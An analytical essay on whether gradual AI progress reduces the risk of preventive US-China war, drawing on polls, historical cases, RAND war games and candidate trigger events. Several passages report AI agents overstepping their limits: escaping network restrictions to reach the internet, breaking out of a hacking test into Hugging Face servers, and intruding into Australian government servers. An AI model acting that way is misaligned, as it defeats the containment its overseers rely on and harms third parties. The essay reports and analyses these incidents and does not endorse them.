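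This is a serious problem for the idea that gradual AI progress prevents war by providing no trigger. Although a steady series of small incidents gives a reluctant government no compelling reason to act, a determined government can use whichever incident suits it as a trigger.

### Would the public support a preventive strike?

Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks surveyed 762 British and 1,273 American adults for *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013). They described a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months and had refused to stop. They randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, along with other details such as whether it was an ally. In Britain, 34 percent supported striking the nuclear sites of a non-democracy, compared with 21 percent for a democracy. The gap in the United States was about 11 points. Participants found a democracy less threatening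 and thought attacking one was more immoral, and these two views explained much more of the difference than their views on cost or the chance of success.

This evidence suggests that Americans would object less to an attack on China than to one on a democratic rival. But the scenario included a deadline and known targets, and a government may have neither with AI. Two-thirds of British participants still did not support attacking the non-democracy.

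Ordinary polls often find more support, partly because of how their questions are worded. In one Pew poll, 58 percent of Americans thought it more important to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons, even if that meant military action, than to avoid a conflict. The American Conservative's *U.S. Public Support for Attacking Iran Much Weaker Than It Appears* objects that this wording implies military action would succeed. A 2024 survey by the University of Oklahoma found that 50 percent favoured the United States acting alone to stop an Iranian bomb.

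In *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea* (2019), Haworth, Sagan and Valentino found a similar problem in polls from 2017. In a Gallup poll, 58 percent favoured military action if peaceful efforts failed, but the question didn't specify the action or its consequences. When the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked about air strikes on North Korea's nuclear production sites, support was 40 percent. In the paper's own survey, 3,000 Americans read that North Korea had tested a long-range missile and the United States was considering a response. Most opposed a first strike, but about a third would have supported even a nuclear one, according to Hot Air's *One-third of Americans would support a preemptive nuclear strike on North Korea* (2019). An expected million civilian deaths made no significant difference to many of these supporters.

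Describing a threat as nuclear does not seem, by itself, to raise public support for force much. Anderson and Reiss (2018), in *Law and Public Intuition on the Use of Force, Part 2*, asked 1,000 Americans when force would be justified against various threats. Making the threat nuclear instead of conventional usually raised support for conventional force by no more than 3 percentage points, and its imminence mattered considerably more. They did not ask about strikes to stop a country from acquiring nuclear weapons, so their results bear only indirectly on preventive action.

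Evidence about AI is much thinner. The forum post *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot with 42 people from an online group interested in AI. About half of them imagined being president and learning that a Chinese AI system had begun improving itself rapidly, and that China would soon hand it control of its military. The president's advisers unanimously recommended a strike, but only 38 percent of these participants authorised it, which would be about 8 out of 21. With a group that small, the true figure among similar people could plausibly be from about 20 to 60 percent, and members of such a group are not typical voters.

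People seem much more willing to compete. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons* (2025) reported a Gallup survey in which 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent if another country was building them. This is like the response to Sputnik, and politicians risk far less by calling for competition than by proposing to bomb a data centre.

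### Leaders who do not wait for the public

Politicians pay attention to public opinion. In *Public opinion and decisions about military force in democracies* (2020), Tomz, Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo report experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when they read that the public favoured it.

But a leader can act without public support. In a YouGov poll taken a few days before the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, only 16 percent of Americans wanted their military to join the conflict between Israel and Iran, but President Trump ordered the strikes anyway. The bombers flew from the United States undetected, as The Washington Times (2026) recounts, so the public learned of the strikes when they were over. In a CNN poll soon afterwards, 56 percent disapproved. A long war needs soldiers, money and usually allies, but a short raid requires little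 from the public, and an attack that the government keeps secret, like Israel's on Syria's reactor, requires even less.

Autocracies presumably need focusing events less than democracies do. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 after months of massing troops and without any sudden provocation. President Putin justified the war largely with old complaints about NATO and Ukraine, and the state punished people for calling it a war. Yet some autocracies have invented incidents to justify war. In 1939, Nazi Germany staged an attack on its own radio station at Gleiwitz the night before it invaded Poland.

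China's leaders can also adjust public anger to suit their policy. Jessica Chen Weiss, in *Powerful Patriots* (2014), compares two crises with the United States. The authorities allowed large protests in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented protests in 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, note that scholars have also applied Kingdon's framework to authoritarian countries. Officials there still have limited attention and must persuade one another, so a shock could matter within the leadership even if public opinion counted for little.

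The lack of a dramatic event probably restrains an elected government more than it restrains China's government, but China has the stronger motive for preventive action because it is falling behind in AI.

### The AI alarms of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software. Epoch AI later found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. But nobody had suffered a visible disaster, and the immediate response was to repair software. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards.

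The alarm in September had more to do with what people said and did than with any one model. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, public attention to the danger surged, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly.

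These polls show widespread worry, but they don't show that the events of September caused it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reported that opposition to new data centres nearby, which people can see being built, had risen 12 percentage points since February and March, to 61 percent, while broader views of AI had stayed stable.

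On 29 September several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the news site Transformer. None had become law. Trump and Xi had meanwhile agreed to talk about AI safety.

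The accord and the bills targeted American developers, which fits Kingdon's account. The people who raised the alarm accused their own employers of recklessness, and campaigners had spent years preparing audits, licensing schemes and testing rules. An adviser would have had trouble presenting the sabotage of Chinese laboratories as a response to a resignation in San Francisco.

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, had already raised the idea of attacking Chinese data centres, though. The Washington think tank CNAS published his *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August, and CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) featured it on 2 September, ahead of Xi's visit to Washington. Taiwan's 蕃新聞, in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), reports that Stokes wants the United States to rehearse how and when it might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. At an online event on 4 September, Stokes discussed means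 ranging from diplomacy to physical strikes on data centres, and acknowledged that strikes could lead to full-scale war. Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) brought the idea to a wider audience.

Hu Xijin, former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, replied that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and retaliate against the American mainland. The American arms analyst William Hartung called the idea extremely reckless.

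Neither Stokes nor Hu was speaking for a government. No serving official in Washington or Beijing appears to have called publicly for force or sabotage against the other's AI programme, although covert plans would not be public. The official American measures against Chinese AI remain export controls and accusations of copying. The CNAS report came out before the September alarm, so it cannot have been a response to it. The report is better understood as a proposal that officials could take up if a later event created enough support.

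The people who might use such a window already take the danger seriously. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that most respondents, many of them serving in government, expected AGI-like systems within a few years. The wider public is less focused on China. In a February poll for the technology think tank ITIF (2026), 53 percent of Americans were very concerned about other nations using AI militarily against the United States, and the same share were very concerned about their own government using it to watch them. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that Americans worried about Chinese competition but still made DeepSeek's chatbot the most downloaded app on the Apple and Google stores.

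### Harm that nobody can trace

A catastrophe could change public opinion much faster than resignations did, but only if people could tell that AI had caused it. The source of the oil on Alaska's beaches was clear, but scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. If an engineered virus caused the next pandemic, its genome might not show that its makers had used an AI model. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, early reports did not establish whether AI was involved. Even when AI's role is clear, people may want more AI to find vaccines or defend networks.

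To justify an attack on a rival, a government would also have to show which country was responsible. Al-Qaeda bombed the American destroyer *Cole* in October 2000 and killed 17 sailors. In December the CIA still had only a preliminary judgement about al-Qaeda's role, and President Clinton did not retaliate. By the time the Bush administration had settled in, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, thought the attack was "stale". In the earlier example, where extra public support halves every four months, only an eighth of it would remain after a year-long investigation.

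The public sometimes blames an innocent party even when it is unclear who was responsible. In August 2003, nearly two years after the September 11 attacks, 69 percent of Americans in a Washington Post poll thought it likely that Saddam Hussein had been personally involved in them. If no one knew who had caused an AI disaster, a government that already wanted to strike a rival's laboratories might find the public willing to believe that the rival was behind it.

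## Events in AI development that could serve as triggers

AI that improves smoothly can still produce sudden events, because a discovery or a government decision happens on a particular day even if the ability behind it grew for years. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps, and a failure at any step ends it. An AI system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the attack about once in 200 attempts. At 95 percent it succeeds about 8 percent of the time, and at 99 percent about 60 percent. Tests of single steps would show steady improvement, while a foreign government would see an attack that had almost always failed begin to succeed more often than not.

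Jim Mitre of RAND told American senators in March 2025 that AGI might bring the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He gave the example of a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that one attack would leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind. JPMorganChase has suggested that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos could widen the gaps between states "overnight". The jump in April was milder, at about seven months ahead of trend.

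A weapon like Mitre's would work best against an enemy who did not know about it, so its owner would have good reason not to demonstrate it. As a result, no rival might see the most important event.

### Seven candidates

An event can serve as a trigger if a rival can see it and date it. The event should also reveal something about relative power, or the rival has no good reason to act on it. If the event is easy to misread, the rival may attack because of a danger that doesn't exist.

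| Event | Is it sudden? | Can a rival see it? | Does it bear on relative power? | How could a rival misread it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced move to automated AI research | The announcement is, the change is not | Yes | Possibly a great deal | By taking a forecast for a fact |
| Government takeover of laboratories, or a turn to secrecy | Usually | A takeover, yes; secrecy, only as silence | Indirectly | By taking a safety measure for mobilisation |
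| Very large data centre coming into service | No | Mostly, from space | Somewhat | By taking a commercial site for a state project |
| Discovery of stolen model weights | Yes | Only the victim, at first | Yes, it narrows the gap | By blaming the wrong thief |
| Demonstrated military or code-breaking ability | Yes | Only if someone reveals it | More directly than the others | By taking a theoretical result for a usable weapon |
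| Loss-of-control incident | Yes | If it causes harm outside or the company reports it | Little by itself | By taking an accident for an attack |
| Leader's claim of dominance | Yes | Yes | None by itself | By believing it |

The easiest events to see are often poor evidence about power, because a leader can announce anything.

### Announcements and boasts

American companies made several announcements in 2026 that a rival could have treated as a trigger. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. In November, Anthropic made a declaration about the pace of AI-assisted research.

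A Chinese official trying to date the automation of American AI research could have picked any of three company announcements made within three months. But the companies did not say in any of them that the research had become automatic, and at the end of November Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor without people. The companies also presented the announcements as reasons for caution, which would make it harder for Beijing to portray any of them as a bid for dominance.

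Claims of dominance have had serious effects before, whether or not they were true. After Sputnik, Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when the Soviet Union had only a handful that could reach the United States. The boasts added to American fears of a "missile gap" and helped justify a large American build-up. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, said publicly that American nuclear forces could absorb a Soviet first strike and still hit back at least as hard. Some historians count this public humiliation among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba. Neither claim led directly to an attack, but each gave the other side a reason to take risky or expensive steps.

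### Secrecy and government control

A halt in publication can also reveal a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin, correctly, that they must be working on a bomb. The Soviet Union, which also had spies in the West, started its own bomb programme.

An analyst who tried the same method on American AI laboratories in late 2026 would have found contradictory evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their records of pretraining loss, but in the same two weeks they withheld the details of their most sensitive discoveries in cryptography. Companies also keep secrets from each other, so a laboratory that stops publishing may be worried only about competitors.

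A government takeover of AI laboratories would be easier to date, and it would look like preparation for a contest between states even if the government mainly feared an accident. Amodei wants the American government to be able to block the training of a dangerous model. A law granting that power would restrain American companies, but a suspicious official in Beijing could see it as a first step towards a state programme.

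### Data centres and stolen models

A very large data centre takes many months to build, and satellites can photograph it throughout. But it may change the balance of power less than its size suggests. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and a new site adds 100,000. If better methods triple what each chip can achieve every year, the new site adds about as much as a month of that progress. The site matters more if its owner uses it for one enormous training run, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether that was happening.

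A data centre's opening date is also a poor deadline for an attack. Unlike Osirak, a data centre does not become more dangerous to bomb once it is running. An attacker would do more damage by waiting until the owner had installed the chips, which usually account for most of the cost. The better time to strike would be during a training run, before anyone could copy the finished model elsewhere.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it. The theft may go unnoticed for years. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence details of the American bomb in 1945, but he confessed only in January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

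The leading state could similarly discover a theft of its AI weights too late, because it cannot recall the copies. It might still attack the data centres where the thief could run them, and would then be the one taking preventive action. A successful theft would probably reduce the trailing state's motive to attack, at least until the leader built something much better.

### Code-breaking in late 2026

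The clearest recent example of a demonstrated ability came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published results in lattice cryptography found by an unreleased Claude model. The most prominent result was a new quantum attack. Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption methods meant to resist future quantum computers, and two current American standards belong to it.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier and published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The panel concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. It would need vastly more computation to break them than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few. The attack mattered because it showed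 that enlarging lattice systems of this kind in a certain way would add much less security than cryptographers had believed. The panel expected the attack to improve. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for a different kind of lattice system. NIST, the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

This event was sudden and public, but it did little to change the balance between states, because Chinese cryptographers could read the papers too. A Chinese intelligence service might have worried more about the unreleased model, because a model that could find these results might find others that Anthropic would not publish.

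Within days that worry had some basis. On 2 December American officials urged a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and referred to unpublished discoveries. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

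The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse. But the companies also moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. An official in Beijing would have to decide whether to trust the companies' statements or treat the earlier migration as a sign that the threat was more urgent.

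The two sets of findings were also easy to confuse. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) covered the lattice papers together with the appeal by the National Security Agency (NSA) and large technology companies for a fast migration, so a reader could have concluded that the papers had caused the appeal. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses behind the government's announcement were unrelated to the lattice papers.

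The unpublished weaknesses are more directly relevant to relative power, because the American government learned of them before its rivals did. China might suspect that American intelligence used that time to read Chinese messages. Nothing in the joint statement supports that suspicion, but China cannot rule it out. How China interpreted the announcements is not publicly known.

Even a very suspicious government would do better to change its own encryption than to resort to sabotage. A state that planned to win by breaking codes would also be unlikely to tell everyone to replace them. Britain, for example, kept its wartime breaking of the German Enigma machine secret for almost thirty years. The disclosure is therefore some evidence that the United States was not relying on these weaknesses to gain a decisive advantage, although it may have kept other discoveries secret.

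### The model that reached the internet

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI accessed the public internet without permission. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported a week later that the agent had found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools.

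OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A foreign government that relied on OpenAI's announcements could have believed for those three weeks that training was still paused.

The pause provided almost no evidence about relative power. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, eleven days of progress amounts to about 0.4 points, less than the gap between two ordinary releases. A rival might have been more interested in what OpenAI did during the pause. It tested the repaired restrictions by having teams of AI agents try to break out, and they found previously unknown flaws. The exercise also uncovered a flaw in widely used software that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems.

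An incident that damaged a rival's own systems would be much more dangerous. The Straits Times opinion article *US v China* (2026) recounts that on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington in September, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Reuters reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Australia is an American ally and could accept that a company had lost control of its model. If the servers had belonged to China's defence ministry, Chinese leaders would have had to consider whether Washington had ordered the attack and was using the company as an excuse, because the victim may be unable to tell an accident from a deliberate intrusion.

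There is no public sign that China treated either incident as a reason for hostile action. Washington took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but not necessarily in response to these two, since Trump and Xi had already told their officials in May to set up a channel for talks on AI (CNAS, 2026). A hotline would let Washington explain an accident within hours, but it could not prove that the explanation was true.

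### How players respond to invented events

RAND has used games to explore what American officials might do after events like these. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants advise the president during an invented crisis, and someone playing the national security adviser chairs the meeting. Girven, describing the series for RAND, counts 52 two-hour runs across nine scenarios. The runs total more than 1,400 player hours, which implies an average of at least 13 players per run.

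*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned from American intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold it claimed was AGI.

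Both events were sudden, but the players could not tell from either one how close anyone was to a decisive advantage. They had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

Although the players had all received the same news, their views of the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who believed the advantage was large wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China favoured speeding up American AI or obstructing Chinese AI, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead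 in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

Many of the proposals would have helped America compete, such as investing more, loosening energy rules and giving companies access to government data, some of it classified. These proposals resemble the American response to Sputnik more than the attack on Osirak.

RAND also ran a loss-of-control scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes players acting as the president's most senior security advisers. The danger came from AI itself, so the players had to manage a crisis in which a rival power was not the obvious culprit.

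These games have considerable limits. Girven says they are meant for preparedness, not prediction. Players had two hours to make a decision that real officials might debate for weeks. They were also responding to a crisis that someone had already identified for them, whereas actual intelligence about a Chinese moonshot might come in fragments over a year. And because the players advised an American president, the games provide little evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond to an American breakthrough.

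Another game, Intelligence Rising, has the rivals play together, typically as four teams that represent technology companies and governments such as China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has been growing over time. "Sometimes" could mean a few games or many, and attacking in a game has no real consequences for the players. Still, the trailing side has the motive that the theory of preventive war predicts, and it acts to prevent deployment, which is easier to date than a level of ability.

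### Creating a marker on purpose

Governments and companies could create a marker in AI development where the technology has no natural one, much as Schelling's parachutist can make a hill the meeting place by mentioning it before the jump.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a trigger for American law. A company that trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei accepts that AI's role in building AI falls on a broad spectrum and wants "a principled way to draw a line" on that spectrum. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

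The wait would slow progress only modestly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI takeoff from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland belongs to the same forecasting group, so these estimates are not independent. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day promise so lame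 that he can "hardly find words for it".

A four-month delay could still matter between rivals. If it applied only to the American leader and China trailed by seven months, it could remove more than half of the lead. That would weaken China's motive for preventive action, although it would also make it hard to win support for the rule in Washington. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

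A known schedule can also prevent false alarms. Under an agreement signed in 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. If American companies announced when each wait began and ended, Chinese analysts would have less reason to see an ordinary change at a laboratory as sinister.

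But a missile test barely changes the balance of power, whereas the end of a waiting period might begin a rapid rise in American strength. A declining state does best to attack shortly before such a rise, and it would know the date from the schedule. In the earlier example, a state needed three months to prepare sabotage. If it started after the announcement, a 60-day wait would be too short, but a 90-day wait would give it just enough time. A longer wait could therefore make an attack easier. But without any wait, the same state would have to start preparing on much weaker evidence, before the new model existed.

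The wait would probably do more to calm a rival than to provoke one. While it lasted, China could ask the Americans to extend it, and they would agree to that much more readily than to dismantling something already in use. China would also have little reason to treat the end of the wait as its last chance to attack, because research would have continued throughout with a slightly older model. The delay is modest, which disappoints Häggström, but it also means that little would change on the final day. This reasoning would fail if Chinese leaders believed that one particular model would give the United States an unstoppable lead, because they would then have a strong reason to attack before the wait ended.

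The rule could also miss important improvements made in small steps, because a company might train a series of models, none of them "significantly" better than the last, and never have to wait. Lifland had to assume that the rule covered every small improvement, and described the assumption as generous. China would also need some way to check that a company was waiting. An American agency or outside evaluators working inside the company might be able to check this, but Beijing would have little reason to trust them.

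*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a different kind of marker, a series of thresholds at which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before continuing. They would judge when a model reached a threshold partly by its perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold. If Chinese laboratories used the same scale and the same test text, both governments would at least have the same measure, though they could still disagree about what a result meant for military power.

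An unmistakable pause might be a better signal than either proposal. Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. A pause that gave up part of the American lead would be harder to dismiss as a gesture than a promise to wait two weeks. But Lifland also says that if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States should resume slowly and try to slow China down. Chinese leaders who knew of this plan might suspect that the pause was only a step toward sabotage.

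## The case that gradual progress reduces the risk of war

If AI progress never offers an obvious moment to attack, perhaps nobody will. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argued roughly this in February 2026.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", probably over a longer period than some of its advocates think. It will also arrive unevenly. Mazarr doubts that even enormous intelligence will bring proportionate gains in biology, scientific discovery and strategy, where many causes interact and chance matters a great deal. Where AI does help, people may still need years to confirm its discoveries and manufacture what it designs. Developers will probably also need new training methods and more complicated combinations of chips, which would make progress even more uneven. Neither country will therefore face a rival that is suddenly ahead in everything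 or have a single chance to dominate the other for good.

Mazarr allows for two exceptions. A single, profound threshold might still appear and force a government to contemplate strategic defeat. A government might also wrongly believe that such a threshold was close and act on that belief.

### Why small steps are not enough

A state can have a reason to attack even if no single moment stands out. Israel attacked Iran in 2025 after Iran had built up its nuclear program for years, and in the basic model of preventive war a smooth rise in power is as dangerous as a jump of the same size over the same period. A rival has less reason to attack if the whole shift in power is slow or small. Mazarr's case therefore depends much more on unevenness and delay than on progress coming in a thousand small steps.

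The benefit of uneven progress depends on how many fields the leader must be far ahead in to achieve dominance. Suppose AI has an independent 10 percent chance of giving the leader an overwhelming lead in each of ten fields. The chance of dominance is one in ten billion if it requires all ten leads, but 65 percent if any one is enough.

An advance in one field would probably not be enough against a nuclear power. To disarm China, the United States would have to find its submarines, find its mobile launchers and stop any missiles that survived. If each task had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance of achieving all three would be one in a thousand. But assuming independence makes Mazarr's case look stronger than it is, because an AI that solved one of these problems would probably help with the other two.

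Production delays help the country that is behind less than they seem to. If each country needs two years to turn an AI's design into working weapons, and China gets the design seven months after the United States, China still gets the weapons seven months later. The delay does give China up to two years to notice what the Americans are building and prepare a defence. But a cyberweapon needs no factory, so China might get hardly any warning of one.

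### What makes leaders consider an attack

Burdette and Demelash developed a framework for judging when a state might be tempted to start a preventive war over AGI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark lists their four variables in his newsletter, Import AI: the shift in power a government expects, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The effect of smooth progress on these variables depends on its speed.

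| What a government weighs | If progress is smooth and slow | If progress is smooth and fast |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Small in any one year | Possibly large within a year |
| Effectiveness of an attack | Low, because knowledge and models have time to spread | Possibly higher, if the newest work is still in a few places |
| Cost of an attack | Very high between nuclear powers | Just as high |
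| Inevitability of conflict | Time to build trust, or to lose it | Little time for either |

Slow progress makes an attack less attractive on the first two counts, has little effect on the third, and could make an attack either more or less attractive on the fourth. Fast progress also discourages an attack in one way, because it gives the attacker less time to prepare.

According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. Officials can hold these beliefs whether or not they are true. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI.

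Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios for preventive action and concluded that war was unlikely. But they thought a state was more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of their paper, makes this comparison for "preventive attacks", a broader term than war. Both versions conclude that war is unlikely, which doesn't imply that sabotage is unlikely.

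By the second finding, an attack by the leading country is the greater worry, although most of the debate about MAIM concerns an attack by the country that is behind. The finding is plausible. A state that already had AGI would know that AGI was possible, and might use it to make an attack more effective or retaliation less damaging. The trailing state would have to act on a forecast, against a stronger opponent. Jacob Stokes's suggestion that the United States rehearse ways to keep China from reaching AGI also concerns action by the leader.

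Gradual progress makes a monopoly harder to define. A country that is seven months ahead always has some ability that its rival lacks, but the rival gains that ability seven months later, and by then the leader has a newer one. No such temporary monopoly is worth a war if progress is slow, but if progress is fast, seven months of sole possession could be extremely valuable, and the leader might well want to extend them.

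### If automated research opens a gap

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, object that automated AI research could quickly open a large gap. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes similar reasoning in San Francisco and Washington, where many people believe that whoever automates AI research first will win, and that China is not close to automating it.

Suppose the United States and China are both advancing by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, with China seven months, or about 8 points, behind. The United States then automates enough research to double its pace. China gets the same speed-up when it reaches the same level seven months later, by which time the gap has grown to 16 points. If the speed-up is tenfold instead, the gap reaches 82 points, and it stops growing there only if China's speed-up is equally large. If China has fewer chips and manages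 only a fivefold speed-up, the gap widens by another 70 points every year.

American progress is smooth throughout this example, apart from the change of pace. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that something like the milder version may have begun, at least at one company.

The best reply is that a lead in AI ability takes time to become usable power. An American AI might design a way to track submarines, but somebody would still have to build the sensors, put them in the ocean and test them. Until then, China could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and it could use the time to copy or steal what the Americans had. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

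This is a good answer to the fear of sudden defeat but a weaker one to the fear of preventive action, because China could still stop the American weapons in the years between the breakthrough and their completion. If Chinese leaders expected to catch up in that time, they could wait. If they expected to fall further behind, they would see the danger while they still had time to attack. The argument that gradual progress reduces the risk of war therefore depends on the rivals staying fairly close, or at least expecting to.

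### What Chinese experts expect

In support of this argument, Mazarr wrote in February that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw no moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They viewed the competition as gradual and thought that putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

Some analysts had already disputed part of this account. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, argued that the Chinese party-state now regarded general intelligence as "both attainable and necessary". It cited, among other evidence, a statement by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, though chief executives of AI companies tend to make such claims in every country. In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, China then promised to explore paths to AGI, which the plan listed separately from general-purpose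 AI models.

A government can want AGI without expecting to reach it quickly. Qian finds that many prominent Chinese scientists think human-level intelligence will require robots or other machines that act in the physical world and learn from what happens, which is a much slower process than AI rewriting its own code. This theory is also convenient for a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not yet convinced that AGI is about to change everything.

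This fits Mazarr's description well, but it means China's calm depends partly on a disputed theory of how AI will develop. If the American laboratories are right about software, Chinese leaders could discover late that the contest was moving faster than they had thought.

The Americans could be surprised too. Qian points out that Chinese companies are automating their own work without calling it a path to AGI. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. An American analyst who searched Chinese speeches for talk of AGI could miss all this and then panic when the results appeared, and if Burdette and Demelash are right, leaders are more dangerous when they are frightened.

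Chinese writers said much more about AI after February. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking ability and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. Mazarr had predicted that dangerous incidents of this kind might begin within months. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, published on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction. Zhong blamed America's light regulation and called for better safeguards, but did not treat the incident as an American bid for dominance.

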